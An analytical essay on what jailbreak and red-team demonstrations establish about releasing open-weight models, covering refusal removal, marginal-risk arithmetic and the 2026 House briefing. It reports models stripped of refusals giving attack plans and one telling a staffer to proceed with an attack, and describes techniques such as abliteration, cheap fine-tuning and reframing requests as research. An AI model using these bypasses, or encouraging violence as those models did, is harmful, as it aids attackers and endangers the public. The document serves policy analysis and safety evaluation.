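# What red-team demonstrations of jailbroken models can establish about the risks of releasing open model weights

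## Open weights, safeguards and jailbreak demonstrations

In a jailbreak demonstration, someone gets an AI model to answer a request that its safeguards should block, such as a request for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Academic researchers, journalists and government bodies have all run such tests, some of them as red teams, which play the attacker in order to find weaknesses. People often cite the results in the debate over open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. They argue that a developer should not publish a model that has given a harmful answer. Whether the answer supports that conclusion depends on what the testers did to the model and what they compared its answer with.

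### What a developer publishes

A language model computes its output using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts through training until the output is useful. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, describes a scale of access. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, people can use it through a chatbot, send it requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API), or fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) through a service the company runs. In all these cases the company does not release the weights, and the model counts as closed. At the open end, the developer posts the weights for download, sometimes with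 the training data and code. Most releases that the press calls "open source" lack the data and the training code, so "open-weight" is the more accurate name.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models now only 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones, depending on the capability. People have good reasons to want them. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' data to anyone, and a small team can adapt one to a minority language that a large company would ignore. Researchers also depend on them. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a review by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), most of the studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals needed the weights.

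### Safeguards in the model and around it

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use. Developers build some safeguards into the model during training. They reward the model for declining certain requests, which builds a tendency to refuse into the weights. They can also remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Other safeguards are part of the service through which people use the model. A filter, usually a separate and smaller program, screens requests and answers. Staff and software monitor use for patterns of abuse, and the company can close the accounts of customers who misuse the model.

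Releasing the weights separates safeguards trained into the model from those that operate outside it. Anyone who downloads the weights also gets the trained refusals. The developer can publish a filter alongside them, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who runs the model can trivially disable the filter. The developer also cannot ban someone from using a private copy or read logs of its use. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release, so the remaining risk depends largely on whether that training survives further training by others.

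Safeguards mostly do not withstand tampering once a model's weights are open. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, a team led by the university and the research group FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and successfully tampered with every one. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cites work that cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to roughly one percent for less than $200. Refusal removal means altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing. One common form, abliteration, edits the weights directly and needs no further training data. Refusal removal can damage the model, sometimes making it perform measurably worse than the original. Researchers are trying to build refusals that resist tampering, with limited success so far.

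Most people could not strip a model's safeguards themselves, but Tse and colleagues observe that they can download a copy that a professional team has stripped and posted. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports about 7,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face that someone had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. For now, size is a better obstacle than skill. The largest open-weight models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with its 2.8 trillion parameters, will not run on home hardware. *Guardrails Under Test* calls this a logistics barrier rather than a safety property, since somebody with the hardware could run a stripped copy as a service for anyone with an account. That seems right, though far fewer people are able to set up such a service than to download a model.

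Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, while a developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which Hugging Face users were downloading over 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not withdraw. A hosting site can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think that this stops many casual users, but it does not remove the copies people already hold. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

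A developer that keeps its model's weights closed can suspend the model and add safeguards after a jailbreak, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. On June 12 the US government issued an export-control directive on the model. Anthropic said it understood the reason to be a jailbreak, according to a statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*. The company suspended the model for every user, built a new filter, and restored access at the start of July. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that, by Anthropic's account, the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce between company and government. Had Anthropic published the weights, neither the suspension nor the new filter would have affected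 the copies in circulation.

### Four ways of getting a harmful answer

Elicitation is testers' term for the effort to bring out the most a model can do. There are several kinds, which differ in the access they require and the questions they can help answer.

| Kind of elicitation | Access it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: wording or disguising a request so that the model answers | An ordinary account or API; works on open and closed models | Do the safeguards hold in the model or service as users find it? |
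| Refusal removal: altering the weights so that the model stops refusing | The weights, or in some cases a company's fine-tuning service | What does the model produce once its refusals are gone? |
| Malicious fine-tuning: further training to remove refusals and raise ability at harmful tasks | As for refusal removal, plus suitable data, computing power and expertise | How much could a skilled and well-funded attacker get out of the model? |
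| Added tools: connecting the model to web search, documents or other software | An API is enough, but with the weights no provider can watch or intervene | What can the model do with information or functions that it lacks on its own? |

Journalists and politicians mostly see demonstrations that use prompting, because it takes few resources. Prompting also works fairly often on closed models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) collected developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Attackers who had ten tries with specially written inputs got past the safeguards about half the time. Attacks and defences have both changed since, so the figure applies only to that period.

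The evidence a prompting test provides about the risks of releasing weights depends on whether testers run it on a closed service or an open-weight model. On a closed service, they are testing the model and its filters together. If the filters stop them, they learn little about the weights, since a downloaded copy would have no filters that its user did not want. If they get through, they have found a flaw in the service, which is useful to the company but shows little about what would change if it released the weights. Their success may even weaken the case for keeping the weights closed, because it suggests that the closed version protects the public less than people suppose. On an unmodified open-weight model, a refusal offers little reassurance because someone can modify the model to remove it.

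Tests that modify the model come closer to conditions after release. Tse and colleagues say that ordinary question-and-answer tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, while tampering tests give a tighter estimate of the upper bound. Few developers run tampering tests. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND review by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), examined the published evaluations of 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. It proposed four criteria for testing suited to open weights. The evaluations of one family met all four, and those of most families met none.

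Even a thorough test covers only what a model can do at the time of testing. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that had learned almost nothing about biological threats in training could still answer questions on the subject when given a text that contained the answer. People will keep running a published model for years, with search tools and add-ons that did not exist when the developer tested it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. This is a fair point about absence of evidence, but it leaves open how much a positive result shows.

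### From a harmful answer to a case against release

To get from a jailbroken model to the conclusion that its developer should not publish the weights, one has to establish five claims:

1. The model answers the harmful request.
2. The answer is correct, and complete enough to use.
3. The answer helps a person more than the other sources that person could turn to.
4. More harm follows with the release than would have followed without it.
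5. The added harm outweighs the benefits of the release.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next, because a model may answer incorrectly, answer correctly but add nothing to what is in a textbook, or help someone who was never going to hurt anybody. Inference in the other direction is safer. If people who use a model do better at a dangerous task than people who do not, the model must have given them something usable.

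The usual measure of a jailbreak, the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. It shows only whether the model's refusals can be bypassed. With open-weight models, someone can nearly always remove the refusals, so a demonstration that stops there tells its audience something they could have assumed. The rate has little to do with what a model knows, and it doesn't measure the quality of the answers. *Guardrails Under Test* reports a pilot run of a benchmark by the group Tech Against Terrorism, in which testers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. When the testers kept the technical content of a request the same but changed the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research, the share of requests answered rose from 17 to 42 percent. Two models without their safety training answered 89 and 100 percent.

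Somebody who knows the subject has to check whether the answers are correct, because "confident nonsense carries no uplift", as the article puts it. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise use. To assess it, the testers didn't only count refusals. They also had software run equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person would have found in a comparable time, and graded the difference between that material and the models' answers. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public material, and nine of those models gave accurate operational detail.

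This is much better evidence than a refusal count, and it partly supports the third claim. But the test only compares two texts. Nobody tried to use either one, and a reader who lacks the equipment or practical skill may get no further with the better text. The article also replies to sceptics that a search comparison looks for one decisive disclosure, while a person drifting towards violence may gain more from months of small corrections and encouragement. If so, tests built on single questions understate the help. Only studies of people using models over time could settle which effect is larger.

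The Fable 5 jailbreak does not seem to establish the third claim. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said that the technique had turned up a small number of minor software vulnerabilities, all previously known. Financial Express reports that in Anthropic's own testing, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. But if it is correct, the model answered accurately and gave an attacker only what other models already offered.

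The fourth claim is about the world rather than the model, so it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the release. The marginal risk is the difference between that outcome and the outcome with the release. Misuse already happens: Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. But to support the fourth claim for a particular model, one would have to know which of those attacks would have failed, or killed fewer people, if its weights had stayed private. An attacker who used a closed chatbot did not need those weights, and one who used an older open-weight model would still have that model even if the developer of a new one kept its weights private.

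No red-team test measures the benefits of a release, so the fifth claim always needs other evidence and a judgement. Bengio and colleagues say that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, though this depends on how much risk the people deciding will tolerate. Two officials could therefore agree on every fact about a jailbreak and still disagree about whether to release the weights. They might also disagree less than they think, because a developer has options between publishing at once and never publishing. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 first, then opened the API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

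## Marginal risk and how to calculate it

Early research on the dangers of open-weight models often left out what would have happened without them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, checked seven earlier studies of misuse and proposed a six-step procedure for assessing marginal risk. The 25 authors came from universities and from organisations that publish or promote open models, among them Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Phishing, in which fraudsters send emails that pass for genuine ones, illustrates the steps:

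1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and what resources they have. A lone fraudster and a state intelligence service would go about phishing differently.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. Fraudsters sent phishing emails long before language models could write them.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
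4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. If a filter catches a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it, the model may add little.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against any new risk, including with the help of open models.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Six of the seven studies were incomplete, and four of them, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, offered no evidence on the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues said that these studies could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk to society, but did not call them flawed.

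They also applied the procedure to two kinds of misuse and got opposite answers. For software that searches automatically for security flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the new ones too, and a company running a closed model would struggle to tell a criminal looking for flaws from an engineer doing the same. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged the marginal risk considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models let non-experts make them on a laptop or phone, and victims had already suffered. The first result depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. Models have improved a great deal since February 2024, so anyone who cites that result now needs to recheck that assumption.

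The US government took up the idea within months. A 2023 presidential order required NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, to report on open weights. When NTIA asked for comments, organisations as different as Meta, Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security urged it to consider marginal risk. In its July 2024 report, NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from open-weight models already in circulation. In effect, NTIA compared each release with whichever alternative was already the most dangerous, which gives the lowest estimate of marginal risk.

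Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a law firm's summary, reports that NTIA recommended monitoring instead of restricting the availability of open weights, while keeping restrictions as a later option. But NTIA also wrote that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. It added that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence for restricting a model might arise only after its release. The lack of evidence in 2024 was therefore partly due to timing. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's admission that quantifying marginal risks and benefits is "extremely difficult".

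### The calculation

A short formula shows what one would have to quantify:

Marginal risk = harm per success × (attempts × success probability with the release − attempts × success probability under the comparator)

Harm per success is the average damage from one successful attack, measured in deaths or money. Attempts are the number of times people try an attack in a year, and the success probability is the share that succeed.

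Suppose people attempt some kind of attack 200 times a year, and 2.5% of those attempts, or five, would succeed if a developer released a new open-weight model. The number of those successes that the release adds depends on how often the attackers would have succeeded without it.

| Comparator (invented figures) | Success probability under the comparator | Successes a year under the comparator | Successes the release adds |
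|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 2 | 3 |
| Existing open models | 2% | 4 | 1 |
| Jailbroken closed models | 2.4% | 4.8 | 0.2 |

If each success did $1 million of damage, releasing the same model would add $3 million, $1 million or $200,000 of harm a year, depending on the comparator. Two analysts could therefore agree on every test result and still differ by a factor of fifteen in their estimates of the added harm.

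Now suppose a red team reports an attack success rate of 100% on this model. That result doesn't provide any of the numbers in the formula. The team hasn't counted attackers or estimated the damage from one successful attack. The 100% is the share of requests the model answered, which differs from the 2.5% rate at which attacks succeed because an attacker also has to get the materials and avoid arrest. The team also hasn't measured how often attackers would succeed with the alternatives. Its result is therefore compatible with every row of the table, and with a release that adds no harm.

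Uplift studies get closer, because researchers compare people who have the model with people who don't. If the number of attempts stays the same, the added successes equal:

attempts × success probability under the comparator × (uplift ratio − 1)

The uplift ratio is the probability of success with the model divided by the probability without it. In the example, the ratio relative to existing open models is 2.5% ÷ 2% = 1.25, so the model adds 200 × 2% × 0.25 = 1 success. An experiment can estimate the ratio, but usually for only one part of an attack at a time, and the effect on the whole attack depends on how the parts combine. If an attack has five independent steps and a model makes success at each 25% more likely, the chance of completing all five roughly triples, since 1.25⁵ is about 3.05. If the model helps with only four steps and the attacker can't do the fifth, the chance stays at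 zero. Tse and colleagues therefore tell developers to pay particular attention to "bottleneck capabilities", those that most directly determine whether a harmful outcome is possible.

The choice of comparator also affects whether anyone could measure the difference. At the conventional 5% significance and 80% power, an experiment needs about 1,200 people in each group to distinguish a 2.5% success rate from a 1% rate, and about 375,000 in each group to distinguish 2.5% from 2.4%. Nobody will run an experiment that large, even with a harmless stand-in for the attack. When the alternatives are nearly as dangerous as the new model, the estimate has to come from results on separate steps of the attack and a good deal of judgement.

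The example keeps attempts at 200, but a release could change that number too. People who would never have risked asking a company's chatbot may try an open-weight model because it is free and private. If attempts rose to 240, six would succeed, and the release would add two successes relative to existing open models rather than one. No test of the model could detect this change in attempts. Marginal risk can also be negative, if defenders benefit more from the weights than attackers do.

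### Which comparator to use

In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. There was less agreement on which baseline to use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found them inconsistent in stating their baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Many evaluations have no baseline at all, and Tse and colleagues say that most still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools.

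According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), studies of uplift with weapons and cyberattacks typically compare a model's output, explicitly or implicitly, with what people can find by searching the internet. Some AI statutes also discount information that is already public. This baseline is suitable for estimating how much danger AI as a whole has added, but it overstates what one more release adds because attackers can already use other models.

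A developer deciding whether to offer a model through an API or release its weights would naturally compare the open model with the same model behind the company's safeguards. The result depends on how well those safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is intrinsically safer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. That model is long out of date, but newer closed models have also proved vulnerable to jailbreaks. For a determined attacker, then, the more realistic alternative to an open model is a jailbroken closed model, not one whose safeguards hold.

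But a company can block a jailbreak of its closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. In the invented example, if companies fixed the jailbreaks and attackers used existing open models instead, the comparator would drop from 2.4% to 2%. The release would then add one success a year instead of 0.2, and the developer could not withdraw the weights. Anyone who argues that open weights add little risk because closed models are easy to jailbreak is therefore assuming that companies will not get better at fixing jailbreaks.

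Existing open models are the best comparison for the narrow question of what one more release adds. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, so a developer that published a leading closed model's weights would probably be releasing early what others would have released anyway. If the release adds one success a year and an equivalent model would have appeared after three months, it adds a quarter of a success. Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists tracking the lag between open and closed models among NTIA's recommendations.

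Tse and colleagues decide how much testing an open model needs by how far it is from the closed frontier. Open models that surpass the best closed ones get the most testing, and those well behind get lighter measures. This is practical, but it works only if attackers can use the closed models. Where the safeguards on closed models hold, an open model well behind the frontier could still be the best tool an attacker can get. The comparison should be with whatever attackers would use if the developer kept the weights private, which is likely to differ between a teenager and a foreign intelligence service.

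### Whether small additions accumulate

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases add up as developers keep releasing models. Suppose that attackers make 200 attempts a year and succeed 2% of the time, and that each of ten releases raises the success rate by 0.2 percentage points. Each release adds only 0.4 successful attacks a year, but together the ten raise the rate to 4% and double the number of successful attacks from four to eight. A regulator who approved any release that added less than half an attack a year would approve all ten.

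A series of open releases could reach dangerous levels without any one clear jump. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point in general terms, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls judging open releases against previous ones "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". OpenAI, which compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models before releasing it, acknowledged the problem in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

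The objection is correct, but the fault is in the decision rule, not the subtraction. If each release is measured against the one before, the ten differences add up to the gap between the first baseline and the last model, so the total is missed only if nobody adds them up. One remedy is to measure every release against both today's alternatives and a fixed-year baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists a fixed year among its baselines. Tse and colleagues similarly want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has shifted the threshold for release.

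A fixed baseline still needs a limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how conventional risk management sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risk. If the limit in the example were a 3% success rate, the first five releases would pass and the sixth would not. The sixth developer could fairly complain that its model added no more than the others did. And if models already in circulation had pushed the rate past 3%, refusing a new one would not lower it. A limit on the total is therefore easiest to defend if it is set early and applies to every developer. A practical difficulty, according to GovAI, is that absolute risk is generally harder to measure than marginal risk.

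Another reply is that society adapts. Tse and colleagues place the threshold at the point where the danger outpaces what a society can absorb, so better defences would allow the release of more capable models. If defenders cut every attacker's chances by 0.2 percentage points between releases, the success rate in the example would stay at 2%. But most of those defences would have worked without the releases too, and without the releases the rate would have fallen to zero. Only the defences that open weights made possible count in favour of releasing them. Security teams do inspect and adapt open models on their own systems, so some defences count, but how many would have to be measured.

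Gomes argues that refusing to release weights may move the risk elsewhere, as people turn to foreign providers and unmonitored tools. If so, the release adds less risk than it appears to, because some of that risk would exist without it. His evidence is mostly about other kinds of restriction. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people get round restrictions when they badly want something, but not that a would-be attacker who couldn't download one model would find another just as good.

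### When a rival has already released

A rival's release raises the baseline risk that a developer's model is compared against, so that model can look safer without having changed. GovAI finds that some companies' safety frameworks allow them to lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

Under *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It commits to first confirming that the risk has really changed, acknowledging the adjustment publicly, and keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The reason, according to the text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is that such a release could raise the baseline risk and so limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

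The promise to stay more protective prevents two companies with the same rule from taking turns undercutting each other, because only the more careful one could ever relax. It does not protect against a third company that has no such rule and sets a low standard for everybody. OpenAI also promises to assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If it measures that increase from the level of risk the rival has already created, this condition is another marginal test and has the same weakness.

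Open weights can easily trigger such a rule because they come without a closed service's safeguards. If a company relaxed its safeguards in response to an open release, part of the resulting harm would be due to that release. An analyst who assumes other companies' behaviour stays the same would leave that harm out.

Some critics reject the concept altogether. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* calls it an excuse to keep building dangerous systems because other people are building them too. The post compares AI developers to a laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens so carelessly that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Most people would not accept the laboratory's defence that others were just as careless.

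*Marginal risk is bs* argued that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter replied by supposing three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2%. If one developer stops, the chance is still 96%, so that developer's marginal contribution is 3.2 points, about a thirtieth of the total. Phishing and theft are different because each new attack adds its own damage, whereas this catastrophe can happen only once. The closer it is to certain, the less any one developer adds to the risk. A rule that approves small additions would therefore approve all three developers' releases, even though the chance would fall by 99.2 points if all three stopped.

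## Live demonstrations to lawmakers, including the April 2026 House briefing

On April 22, 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a closed-door briefing where they could type questions into AI models with their refusals removed. The House Homeland Security Committee hosted it with the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE) and opened it to all House members. NCITE belongs to the University of Nebraska at Omaha, and by its own account (2026) its researchers and students led the session, so this was an academic demonstration rather than an official government test. Nickel (2026), in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*, instead describes the presenters as researchers from the Department of Homeland Security, which funds NCITE.

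The models came from developers in the United States and abroad, and the presenters concealed the models' names. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's Republican chair, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress. He said it answered in under three seconds, with ways to find a member and "the best spots to do it". Gabe Evans, a Republican from Colorado, said models without safeguards answered questions such as how to make a nuclear bomb. Andy Ogles, who chairs the cyber subcommittee, was struck that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf".

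NCITE also gave reporters a comparison from its research, in which users asked two models for a plan to attack the celebration of America's 250th anniversary in Washington and "harm as many attendees as possible". The model NCITE called "censored" refused, while an abliterated model gave step-by-step instructions.

Committee members said afterwards that the briefing had made regulation more urgent, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026), which relays a report by Axios. One alarmed member, August Pfluger, chairs the counterterrorism subcommittee. A month before the briefing, he had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to study malicious uses of AI. In his letter, quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026), he wrote that the challenges of countering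 such threats "are not well understood".

The committee invited NCITE back on September 1 to give demonstrations for all of Congress. NCITE (2026) describes seven laptop stations at the event, where visitors learned how the models could radicalise users, propose targets and predict an attack's outcome. A congressional staffer got a plan for a terrorist attack from one model and asked whether to go ahead, and the model replied, "Yes, you should."

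### What the comparison tested

NCITE's comparison isolates the effect of removing a model's refusals if both answers came from the same model, before and after someone abliterated it. Nickel's article doesn't identify the two models. Its examples of censored models are ChatGPT and Claude, which outsiders can't abliterate because they don't have the weights. If the refusing model was one of these, it probably also differed from the abliterated one in size, training data and the filters around it.

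Even a perfectly matched pair shows only one answer from each model, and unmodified models don't always refuse. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 modified open-weight models on requests for material such as election disinformation and criminal instructions. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests on average, and the modified ones with substantially more. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that only 57% of responses in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot were full refusals. In another 15%, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. A lawmaker who watched one model refuse and the other comply would probably overestimate how well ordinary safeguards work.

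The members' questions didn't test whether the answers were correct. A language model produces a wrong answer as quickly as a right one, so getting an answer in three seconds doesn't show that it was correct. As a member of Congress, Garbarino could judge an answer about where to find members. But members often appear in public, so a kidnapper may not need an AI model to find them. Evans was less able to judge an answer about nuclear weapons, because very few people can tell a good one from a bad one.

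The briefing established that the models would answer the presenters' questions, but not that their answers gave anyone more help than a search engine would. The presenters could have tested this by running the same questions through a search engine, but as far as the published accounts show, they didn't.

The "Yes, you should" offers encouragement rather than information, which perhaps makes it a more interesting result. Samuel Hunter, who leads NCITE's project with Joel Elson, told NPR that he worries more about models egging people on than about the information they give. Removing a model's refusals might itself produce the encouragement, since *Guardrails Under Test* notes that abliterated models can behave significantly differently from the originals. If abliteration makes a model more likely to agree with whatever its user proposes, a test that only counts answered requests will miss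 part of the danger. Researchers could check this by asking a model the same question many times before and after abliteration. A single exchange doesn't show how often a model would encourage an attack, or how a lonely and angry person would respond.

### Modified models already in circulation

Ogles was right that these models are easy to get. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, from May 2026, counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* later found more than 8,000 listings under the search term "abliterated". NCITE said in September that there were more than 5,000, up from none in 2023. That is lower than NPR's earlier count, so either NCITE's figure was out of date or the two counted different things.

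The number of listings also overstates the number of distinct models, because people merge models, compress them to run on smaller machines and post the results separately. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use uncensored models, had to trace these relationships to identify the uncensored ones. The number of different underlying models must be well below 8,000, though the growth since 2024 is too large to be explained by how models are counted. Uncensored models have also become easier to make. NPR describes a free program that can automatically abliterate a model in a few minutes.

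In a video after the briefing, Ogles said the software was available "on kind of the black market". NPR pointed out that people download it from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are ordinary, legal sites. The distinction matters for policy because a government can ask a legal company to remove a listing or report how often people download it. Tech Against Terrorism wants governments to track how abliterated models spread.

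Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. A developer should therefore expect its own model to be abliterated, but thousands of abliterated models are already available, so a new release has to be judged by what it adds to them. To show that a new model added to the risk, the presenters would have needed to compare an abliterated copy of it with an abliterated copy of the best older model.

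If the models in the briefing ran on the laptops themselves, as NCITE says such models can, they were a small fraction of the size of Kimi K3. Their answers would then be poor evidence about the largest open-weight releases, the ones regulators are most likely to argue about.

Pfluger concluded that "guardrails need to be attached" to AI, but that conclusion fits the briefing poorly, because the briefing showed that people can remove guardrails. A law requiring every developer to train its models to refuse harmful requests would not have changed the demonstration, since the abliterated models had presumably started out with refusals. To make a difference, a law would have to require refusals that survive tampering, restrict which weights developers may publish, or impose duties on the sites that host modified copies.

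The concealed model names were also a problem for the committee's other work. That same month, its chair and the chair of the House's China committee opened a joint investigation into the risks of adopting Chinese models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). Members had just tried American and foreign models, but without the names they couldn't tell whether the Chinese models gave more dangerous answers than the American ones. If every open-weight model has an abliterated version, a model's country of origin is a poor guide to whether it will refuse.

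### Evidence that extremists use them

In introducing its reprint of Nickel's article, the committee claimed that NCITE's latest findings show extremists "increasingly turning" to unrestricted models. The public evidence for this is thin. NPR calls it anecdotal and gives a few examples. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, says someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. A user on a cybercrime forum recommended the abliteration program to someone who wanted to make scam calls with AI.

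The person in the chat room may have been boasting. Even if the claim was true, showing a trend requires counts from at least two dates, and these would be hard to collect because the models run on private computers and send no usage data to anyone. The evidence on crime is somewhat better. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly build malicious services on uncensored models. Criminals who sell a service, unlike lone extremists, have to advertise, which leaves traces for researchers to find.

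NCITE has also run experiments with people. In *AI-Driven Malevolent Creativity*, Hunter and Elson (2025) studied how people use AI tools, with and without ethical constraints, to come up with new and harmful ideas in response to a social threat. The constrained tool suppressed harmful ideas. The study is better evidence than the briefing of what safeguards do, because people were using the tools for a task. Hunter and Elson suggest that safeguards can prevent people from planning attacks, but this goes well beyond what a count of ideas can show. Comparing constrained and unconstrained tools also can't show by itself whether the unconstrained ones made anybody more dangerous than they would have been without AI.

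The result supports safeguards, though on open weights they affect only people who don't look for a stripped copy.

### Earlier presentations on biological weapons

The argument about search engines came up at a Senate forum on September 13, 2023, in a discussion of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2. Hays and Metzger (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg confronted about Meta's Llama 2 AI*, based their account on two senators and another person familiar with the closed meeting. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, said that engineers he had asked to try the model had obtained a detailed guide to making weaponized anthrax. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone looking for such a guide could find it on YouTube. Harris said that no such guides came up there, and that any that did would be less detailed than the model's.

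The Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) confirms that Harris criticised Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg. Accounts of the reply differ. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims*, a partly machine-written summary of a 2024 Politico report, says Zuckerberg found the information with a Google search while the room laughed. In the earlier account, he only asserted that it was on YouTube, and one senator recalled that the exchange caught people's attention. Either way, Harris claimed that the model gave more help than other sources, and Zuckerberg denied it. A microbiologist could have begun to settle this by comparing the model's answer with the online source, but a senator recalled that the meeting "moved right along" to the next speaker.

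A LessWrong commenter argued that Harris's case required the instructions to be both accurate and hard to find elsewhere, and thought that Llama 2's almost certainly did not meet both conditions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had testified that his company's much better models could not yet give reliable instructions for biological weapons. Another commenter answered that accurate instructions collected in one place are more worrying than fragments that readers have to find and judge for themselves. That seems right, and it makes "it's all on the internet" a weaker reply than it sounds. How much weaker depends on how well people do with each source, which neither commenter had measured.

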